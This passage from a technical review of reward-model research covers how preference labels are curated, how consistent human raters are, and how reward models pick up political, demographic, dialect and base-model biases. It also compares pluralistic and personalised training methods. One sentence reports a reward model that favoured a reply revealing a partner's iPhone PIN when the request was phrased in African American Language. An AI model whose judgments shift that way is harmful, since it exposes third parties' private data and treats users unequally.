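In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked ones as examples. The second stage was automatic and kept a pair if the best current reward model agreed with its label. Otherwise, language models made the final decision. A stricter filter kept a label only if it matched a reward model trained on the human-checked pairs and matched either the language models or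 the best current reward model. The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs, so that the rejected reply became the chosen one.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6. The score on the benchmark that tests real human preferences most directly rose from 64.2 to 77.3. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

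Human checking accounted for much of the gain. In a smaller experiment, it raised the average score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models without human-labelled examples added only 0.1. In another comparison, checking by the same annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, and 3.2 points when they had guidance written for each pair and outside tools.

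These results are strong evidence that curation helps a reward model predict which reply most people would prefer, or which reply matches a known correct answer. They are weak evidence about divided opinions, because the tests mostly designate one reply as better and do not penalise confidence where people are split. The team put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the automatic filter mostly overruled machine-generated labels and did not discard millions of human votes.

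The same filter could do damage if applied to sincere human votes. If a developer deletes the 40 votes for the looser goldfish poem, the remaining 60 are unanimous, and the best-fitting score gap grows for as long as training continues instead of settling at 0.41. Even with β at 1, the policy could end up almost never writing the looser poem. Reversing the 40 votes would have the same effect.

### Different scores from one person

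The studies of disagreement mostly recorded one judgment per person per pair, so some of the disagreement they found may come from raters' own inconsistency. If raters repeat only 80% of their own choices, two raters with identical tastes would also agree on only about 80% of pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed on 73%. Without repeated judgments, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 27% came from different tastes.

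In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on 60 years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and later researchers found that offering a "don't know" option greatly changed survey results.

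The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score. A developer could therefore get different reward models from the same people by asking for scores instead of choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example of one rater's scores | Suggested treatment |
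| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No real attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for an identical friendly greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Faulty measurement | The rater misreads the reply or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question | Fix the task or screen raters |
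| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

The researchers looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They compared the scores each person gave to similar items. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 such pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

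The researchers also measured how consistently each PluriHarms rater scored prompts within topics such as self-harm. For each topic, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, whom they called more consistent, judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the other half's answers are less meaningful, including them would make a safety reward too permissive.

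### How strong the evidence of inconsistency is

The headline counts include many differences that may have been justified. In 71 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts or the replies were not identical, so a rater may have had good reason to score them differently. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, includes 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. This larger count probably includes different models' replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

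In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that the researchers expected raters to score differently. In one such pair, one prompt was about how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other was about how to win the trust of teenagers. In about 106 comparisons, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful, but these still count towards the 240 inconsistencies.

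The other 281 comparisons are a better test of inconsistency, since the researchers judged the prompts equivalent. In about 17% of them, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. The most extreme case involved two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a real difference. A pair about finding weaknesses in an app is more convincing evidence of inconsistency, because 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart even though their average scores were almost the same.

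The four categories are based on even less data. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only 44 exact repeats from PRISM, assigning 25 to "no real attitude", 14 to "constructed preference", 4 to "faulty measurement" and 1 to "genuine preference". They selected these repeats because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the results don't show how often raters lack an attitude or how often people gave identical replies the same score.

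The classification is also partly circular. The researchers categorized exchanges by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, then cited the close link between content and category as support for the scheme. They assigned all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, to "no real attitude", but someone might well find a cheerful greeting charming the first time and irritating the third.

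Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeats as judgments from different occasions, but PRISM participants may have rated some of them at the same time. After the opening turn, participants scored two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies could be identical. One repeated message reads "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person," which few people would type twice in separate conversations. If some repeats appeared together, their scores don't measure stability over time, and a participant might have moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine published examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale.

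Inattention could explain many of the other cases. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. But a rater can pass a check and still read a greeting carelessly, so attention may vary with content too. The slider also adds noise. Kirk and colleagues had warned that scoring on a scale is more demanding than ranking, and participants could not see their earlier scores. If a reward model is trained on preference pairs, a 15-point shift affects it only when the shift changes which reply scores higher.

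The filtering result has a different weakness, because its measure of consistency is how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on a topic, not whether they repeat their answers. Suppose three prompts about self-harm range from a request for help to a request for instructions. A rater who gives all three 90 can count as more consistent than one who distinguishes between them with scores of 10, 50 and 95, even though the measure adjusts for how widely each person uses the scale.

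In the simulation, drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may have come from using a smaller pool of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. The gains from Skywork-Reward-V2 do not settle this, since that team checked labels against other judgments and did not test each rater's consistency.

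There is also evidence that many harm ratings reflect real differences between raters. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Tailoring would not help if the ratings were mostly random. The raters were all in the United States and judged English prompts without seeing replies, so the result may not apply to other settings.

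The concern about missing preferences is still reasonable, but the existing data cannot show how common they are. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure".

Repeat ratings would still not show whether raters interpret the question differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can both be consistent. Their disagreement would look like a difference in taste, although clearer instructions might remove it. Researchers would have to ask raters how they understood the question.

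### Criteria that change during rating

Raters can also change their answers because they have learned something. A person judging goldfish poems may have no rule about false facts until one poem mentions a three-second memory, and may then mark down every poem that repeats the myth. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They identified it while developing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write tests for language model output. People needed criteria to grade the output, but grading it helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

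Criteria drift is a form of preference drift within one person, and it can happen in a single afternoon. Suppose a rater adopts the rule about false facts after judging 60 of 100 poems. If the early poems are shown again, the rater will reverse some of the earlier choices. A simple consistency filter would then mark the rater as unreliable, even though the later judgments are more considered.

The pattern of reversals can help distinguish a new rule from random wavering. If the rater has adopted a rule, most reversals should go against poems with false claims, and the rater should repeat the new choices when the poems appear a third time. Random wavering would produce reversals in both directions. To check this, a developer has to record the order in which each rater judged the replies. Raters could also judge a practice batch first, then revisit their earliest labels once their criteria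 have settled.

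## Tests of which values trained reward models favour

Even a complete record of raters' choices covers only the replies they saw. A reward model trained on those choices can also score other replies, so its scores can reflect preferences that no rater expressed. Researchers can test for these preferences without training a chatbot by having the reward model score each possible answer to a question.

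### Opinion polls for reward models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test for language models built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research's American polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used 493 of the questions to test open reward models.

1. The reward model receives a question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer. One question asks whether it will be good or bad for the country when racial minorities make up most of the population.
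2. The reward model scores that answer, and the researcher repeats this for every other choice.
3. A softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A policy that began with no preference among the answers would give them these shares after training with β = 1.
4. The researcher compares the shares with a group's poll answers. For answers in a natural order, the measure is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale. Dividing by the largest possible distance and subtracting from 1 gives a match between 0 and 1.

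Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question, and a reward model scores those answers 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Softmax converts the scores to shares of about 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%, and the match between these and the group's shares is 0.97.

Elle tested seven reward models. Their match with all respondents in PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot ratings, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. PRISM's options have no natural order, so these figures use a different distance measure. The match varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

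On OpinionQA, the seven models ranked the groups similarly (mean rank correlation 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings). People with incomes below $30,000 ranked high, and people with strongly conservative or liberal views ranked lower. Elle reports that the closest match was with less-educated people from the American South. But the models agreed much less about education (0.42) and region (0.45) than about income (0.91). On PRISM, the correlations for individual characteristics ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

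The reward models differed widely on stereotypes. One test question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer, without further information, is that nobody can tell. Beaver never scored this kind of answer highest anywhere in the test, while the small Pythia-1B tended to favour it.

### Why chatbots trained on feedback leaned differently

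Santurkar and colleagues had found a different lean in finished language models. Base models, which had only learned to continue internet text, best matched moderate people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback best matched liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table compares one model of each type.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
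| --- | --- | --- |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched every group less closely, and the drop was larger than the differences between groups. The main reason is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability, while even Democrats were divided on many questions. Its answers resembled the most common liberal or moderate view, but with more certainty than any group of people showed.

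Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's model matched resemble the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, most of whom were young and had degrees. They do not claim that the contractors caused the lean, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. Feedback does not always have this effect, since a feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models.

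The two studies may disagree partly because one tested finished chatbots and Elle tested reward models. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its starting model, the written examples it was trained on and the strength of its KL penalty, as well as on its reward. The reward models Elle tested also came from other developers and had learned from other people's judgments, or in at least one case from a language model's.

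How both studies measure a match may matter just as much. In the four-answer example, multiplying every score by ten leaves the order unchanged but raises the top answer's share to 99% and lowers the match from 0.97 to 0.67. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score gets 0.83, a better match than one that strongly favours the group's most popular answer.

This could also affect the ranking of groups. If a reward model's shares are nearly equal, it will best match the groups that give the most varied answers, whatever those answers are. People with strong ideological views probably answer more uniformly than others, which would explain why they ranked low. The base models in the earlier study also spread their probability widely and were also closest to people with low incomes. Comparing each group with a set of equal shares would show how much of Elle's ranking comes from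 this effect.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, point out the same problem and also check whether the model's most likely answer matches the group's, a measure that ignores spread. They asked 23 open language models to judge how polite, offensive or intimate a text was. The models' judgements were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The study tested language models acting as judges, like those that label preference pairs, rather than reward models.

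Researchers would need to give a chatbot and its reward model the same questions to find out whether training on feedback moves the chatbot away from the reward model's leanings. Even then, poll answers may not predict what a chatbot writes in conversation. The models Santurkar and colleagues tested declined to answer multiple-choice questions only 1% to 2% of the time, although their training had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

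### Prompts that name a group

If one reward model could judge replies as different groups would, a developer might not need a separate model for each group. Elle tested this by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or an earlier survey answer that identified the group. The effects were tiny, and most reward models matched the target groups better without the added text.

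Language models responded somewhat better to prompts that named a group. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, most moved closer to the named group, but they moved by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Occhipinti and colleagues found that describing the rater moved the models towards majority groups and away from minority groups, a difference hidden by the average effect. These movements were strongest when the models judged offensiveness. A developer who used such prompts to represent a minority could therefore represent it less well.

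### Matched political statements

Comparing the scores of opposing statements is another way to test for political leanings, and it avoids the problem of spread. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) uses 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

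UltraRM, one of the three, was also among Elle's seven reward models, so the same model can favour left-leaning statements and belong to a set that best matches less-educated Southerners. Both results can be true because many such people hold left-leaning views on some issues and the polls cover much more than party politics.

The reward models' political lean varied by topic. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, left-leaning statements about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher.

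To remove human preferences from the training data, the researchers then trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They had searched these collections for political content and removed what they found, which was at most about 2% of the examples. Eleven of the 12 reward models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

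Raters' political opinions can't explain this result, because the labels recorded only whether statements were true. A simple model given only short runs of words reproduced the lean for only one of the four collections, so wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Some left-leaning statements, such as those about climate change, may be closer to the scientific evidence. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning side more convincingly. Fulay and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention that the reward models may have learned about politicised topics before this training.

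### Dialect and self-description

Gaps in what raters see can also influence a reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse reply, and rewrote the requests and replies in the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

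All 17 models picked the better reply less often in the rewritten version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model favoured a refusal when the question about the PIN was in its original wording, but a reply that revealed the PIN when the question was in dialect. When the user's message was in African American Language, every model also scored replies in mainstream English higher than the same replies in the user's dialect.

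Part of the penalty may be for awkward text, since students who spoke the dialect gave the rewritten spellings only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Another comparison used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in African American Language, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference. But those texts had no user message before them, which makes them unlike anything the reward models had trained on.

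Users may not want replies in their own dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a fault, because a better reply should remain better when only the dialect changes. The researchers found little African American Language in the preference datasets and suggest this as a partial explanation.

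A few words of self-description can have a much larger effect. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, treating readers' upvotes as preferences. They compared two copies of the same answer, each with a different opening sentence added. In a reward model built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the copy that began "I am a woman" scored higher than the copy that began "I am a man" about 90% of the time. "I am black" scored higher than "I am white" 79% of the time.

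The openings could also override quality. The reward model normally agreed with the forum's votes 79% of the time. Agreement fell by 9 points when the better answer began "I am a man" and the worse one "I am a woman", and rose by 6 points when the openings were swapped.

Kumar and colleagues found large effects in all seven network designs they tried and concluded that the bias came from the data. The evidence for a shared gender bias is weaker than it looks, because two of the three comparisons in their gender average set an opening sentence against none. In the Llama 2 case, either opening beat none more than 90% of the time. The averages also record only the size of each effect, so they don't show whether every design favoured women. Whatever the source of the bias, the forum's readers had never voted between two such copies, so the reward model was extending their votes to a case they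 had not considered.

### Every possible one-word answer

Surveys and matched pairs only test for preferences that the researcher has thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments from which language models build text, and each vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

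The test covered ten leading open reward models, two of which came from the same developer. One of these two, built from Google's Gemma 2, gave its highest scores to versions of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The other, built from Meta's Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and abuse, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

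Both also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals" and "blacks". The researchers compared the models' rankings with a human one, based on 1.8 million choices by 12,515 website visitors about which of two items they ranked higher. "Black people" came 203rd out of more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the models' average ranking. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in replies that raters rejected as hateful or unsafe. The reward model would then have learned to penalise the word along with the insult, even if no rater intended that.

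On average, a model put two random items in the same order as the human ranking about 65% of the time. Some of the disagreement may arise because the website's visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures rather than chatbot replies. The models also differed considerably among themselves, despite similar training goals. Two models agreed with each other about 78% of the time, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first.

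Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones with similar emotional content, though the effect was significant in only two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. People rating full replies would have little reason to reward a word for being common. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the language model on which each reward model was built.

### Preferences from the base model

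A reward model normally starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and training on preferences then adjusts its weights. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model remains after this adjustment. They used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

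Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

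The same difference appeared in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To measure it, the researchers treated Llama as though someone had produced it by training Gemma on a reward, and worked backwards to that reward with the log-ratio that DPO uses. For each token, they calculated

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability of giving that answer and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps the result near zero for tokens that neither model would ever write. For the smallest Gemma model and a Llama model of similar size, "Freedom" had the highest score of some 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

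To test whether preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. They also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. Anthropic's early assistant had 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so a real project could have more or fewer than the 100,000 or so needed here.

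Training on more data did not always remove the differences between reward models. One built from Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

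One-word answers probably make the base model's influence look larger than it is in ordinary conversation. Raters mostly judge full replies, so their choices provide little evidence about whether "love" is a better complete answer than "freedom", and the base model's weights have more effect on the score. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study also searched for longer high-scoring answers and found some similar patterns, but many of those answers were close to gibberish. Neither study trained a chatbot on the reward models to see whether users would notice a difference.

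### Preferences that no rater supplied

The training runs give the clearest evidence that some of a reward model's preferences do not come from its raters. Two developers who used the same human preference data but started from different language models could get reward models that favour different values.

Such a preference can affect a policy trained on it. The Llama-based model in the 2025 study scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28. If a policy was equally likely to give either answer before training, it would choose "freedom" over "love" about 75% of the time after training with β = 1. The KL penalty would do little to prevent this if the policy starts from the same family of language models, because it would keep the policy close to a model with the same preference.

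A developer could find these preferences by training several reward models on the same votes, each from a different base model. Where the reward models disagree about a pair of replies, the votes have not determined which reply is better, and the developer could ask raters about that pair. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the preference came from the raters, because base models learn from much of the same internet text and may share a bias. Outsiders can run such checks only on open models, and these studies tested only open reward models. The major laboratories had not released any of their own reward models when Christian and colleagues did their first search.

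## Experiments that change the raters or the way votes are combined

A reward model's scores do not show how a chatbot trained on them will behave, so researchers train several chatbots from the same starting model, vary one thing about the human judgments, and compare the results. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied whose ratings they used, how fine the rating scale was, how they handled disagreement among raters, and which training algorithm they ran.

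### Different raters, same training

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, the website that PRISM had used. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. The replies came from an open model without safety filters, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive or helpful. About three people rated each reply, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

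Ali and colleagues report that men saw less toxicity than women did, with odds 18% lower, and that Black participants saw more emotional awareness than White participants did, with odds 44% higher. If half of women called a reply toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

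The researchers then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO, treating the better-rated reply as the chosen one. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. The table gives average differences across the seven models.

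| What varied | Comparison | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' gender | Women rather than men | −0.035 | |
| Raters' politics | Liberals rather than conservatives | | +0.049 |
| Raters' ethnicity | White rather than Black | | +0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points rather than two | −0.044 | |
| Disagreement | All ratings rather than a majority vote | −0.084 | |
| Disagreement | All ratings rather than unanimous ones only | −0.203 | |
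| Algorithm | DPO rather than GRPO | −0.139 | +0.055 |

How disagreement was handled and which algorithm was used had the largest effects. Changing the group of raters moved the scores by 0.05 or less when each group supplied the same number of ratings and the training was otherwise identical. This is not surprising, given how much the raters within each group disagreed.

The results for emotional awareness are hard to interpret because conservative and Black participants gave the replies higher marks for it, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. DPO uses only which reply a rater scored higher, so a habit of giving high marks should not matter much. These raters may have ranked the replies differently, or their high marks may have left less contrast between replies to learn from. The AI judge may also rate emotional awareness more as liberal and White raters do. Occhipinti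 and colleagues found a similar tendency when language models judged politeness and offence. Nobody asked the conservative or Black participants which of the finished chatbots they found more emotionally aware.

### What keeping every rating achieves

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that using everyone's ratings helps even without a record of who disagreed. Averaging the ratings for each reply removes that record but still reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all. Picking one person's rating at random reduced it by 0.146, close to the result for the majority vote.

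The majority vote probably did badly because it was noisy. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random, whereas an average uses all three answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for counting every rating, but weak evidence that training a chatbot on conflicting labels improves it.

Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039. That rule discards about 85% of the 1,761 replies, leaving roughly 260, so the small amount of data could explain much of the poor result. The researchers also lost data when they made the two-point scale by dropping neutral answers from the five-point ratings.

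The comparison of algorithms needs similar caution, because the weak results of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) may reflect the set-up more than the algorithm. GRPO has the policy write several replies to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. It needs a score for every new reply, but participants had rated only the original ones. Combining goals had a clearer drawback. DPO on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, and adding the ratings of emotional awareness shrank that reduction to 0.159 without significantly improving awareness.

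### Training for the worse-off group

A single reward model can predict a minority's choices less accurately than guessing if the minority is small enough. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, and varied how many raters came from each. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42% for the second group and rose from 67% to 72% for the first.

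Their alternative is a trained version of the max-min approach.

1. Start with two reward models and assign each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. While training the policy, check which group's average reward is lower, update the policy to raise that group's reward, and check again.

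The method does not require data on raters' demographic groups. In the tests, it sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, though the researchers had set the number of groups in advance.

The researchers trained chatbots from Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the preferences of three pairs of groups. GPT-4 then compared each chatbot's answers with those of the original model, once by each group's preferences. The table shows win rates averaged over the three pairs.

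| Training | First group (the majority when sizes differ) | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min, equal groups | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Compared with the 10-to-1 case, max-min training raises the minority's win rate by about 12 points and doesn't lower the majority's. But the researchers trained the max-min chatbot on equal numbers from each group, so this comparison changes the data as well as the method. Compared with a single reward trained on equal groups, max-min training raises the second group's win rate by about 4 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, and a win rate from 50 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 4-point gain could be chance.

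In a smaller experiment, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. Max-min training could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible. But when two groups want opposite things, raising the worse-off group's reward must eventually lower the other's.

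*MPO* (2025) lists two practical drawbacks. Balancing competing goals makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models before running reinforcement learning is expensive.

### A reward model for each person

A developer can instead give the reward model the user's identity. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows why pooling preferences hurts minorities most. Suppose 80% of people pick the rhyming goldfish poem 90% of the time and the other 20% pick it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's rate and 56 points from the minority's. A larger majority would move the pooled rate closer to its own rate and further from the minority's.

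Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a reward model that infers a person's tastes from a few earlier choices (two to eight in their main language test). One network turns those choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as input along with the reply. In a test with two kinds of user and a 7-billion-parameter model, their reward model predicted choices with 76% accuracy, compared with 47% for a standard reward model and 50% for distributional preference learning. With four kinds of user and a smaller model, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 53% for both alternatives.

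The users were simulated. One type always chose the reply with the higher helpfulness score, and the other always chose the reply with the higher honesty score. The researchers removed every pair of replies on which the two types agreed, so a reward model without information about who is choosing can hardly beat guessing. The result shows that a few choices can identify a user's type when the types are sharply defined, but it is weak evidence of how much real people would benefit.

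Poddar and colleagues trained policies only for simulated robots. In a maze where people wanted the robot to go to different places, a robot trained on the averaged reward went to the wrong place, while one trained on the personalised reward usually went to the right one. The method needed a common scale to work well, because one user's fitted scores could be far larger than another's. The researchers therefore replaced each raw score with the predicted share of comparisons that the option would win for that user, which amounts to a Borda count for one person.

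*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. Where users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and the best method, which also learns from other users, improved on it by up to 6%. But only one dataset contained human choices, made by five people comparing summaries of Reddit posts. The majority's choice matched each person's 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for personalisation to add.

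### A test with real people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a much more direct test. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated replies for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model further trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each person
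- a Llama model given a written description of the person

People preferred both of the further-trained chatbots to the other two. Learning a code for each person was only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings together. This is the strongest evidence here about personalisation, because the people who supplied the training preferences also judged the resulting chatbots.

The small gain has several possible explanations. PRISM had only about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn someone's tastes. The ratings were also two years old, so preference drift could have made the personal codes out of date. And pooled training can adapt to people indirectly. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style and people who ask about cooking another, the chatbot can learn to choose the style based on the question. A test with more ratings per person, collected just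 before training, would help separate these explanations.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in an identical experiment. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgments much less well than people's own repeated judgments did, were too similar to each other, and were more influenced than real users by a reply's position on the screen. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for showing which method works better on average, but they are much less reliable for showing whether a particular minority gets what it wants, which is the main question in the studies that rely on them.

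| Study | Source of preferences | What the researchers trained | Source of the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ali and colleagues | Real people | Chatbots of 1 to 14 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Automatic labels and GPT-4 | GPT-2 and a chatbot of 7 billion parameters | Automatic measures and GPT-4 |
| Poddar and colleagues | Simulated users | Reward models, and policies for simulated robots | The simulated users |
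| Dong and colleagues | Five real people and two simulated datasets | Reward models | Held-out choices |
| Kirk and colleagues | Real people | Chatbots of 8 billion parameters | The same people |

All these models are small by the standards of 2026. A personalised reward may be less useful with a larger model if the model can infer a user's tastes from the conversation alone, or more useful if it can learn them from fewer ratings.

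### Objections to personalised rewards

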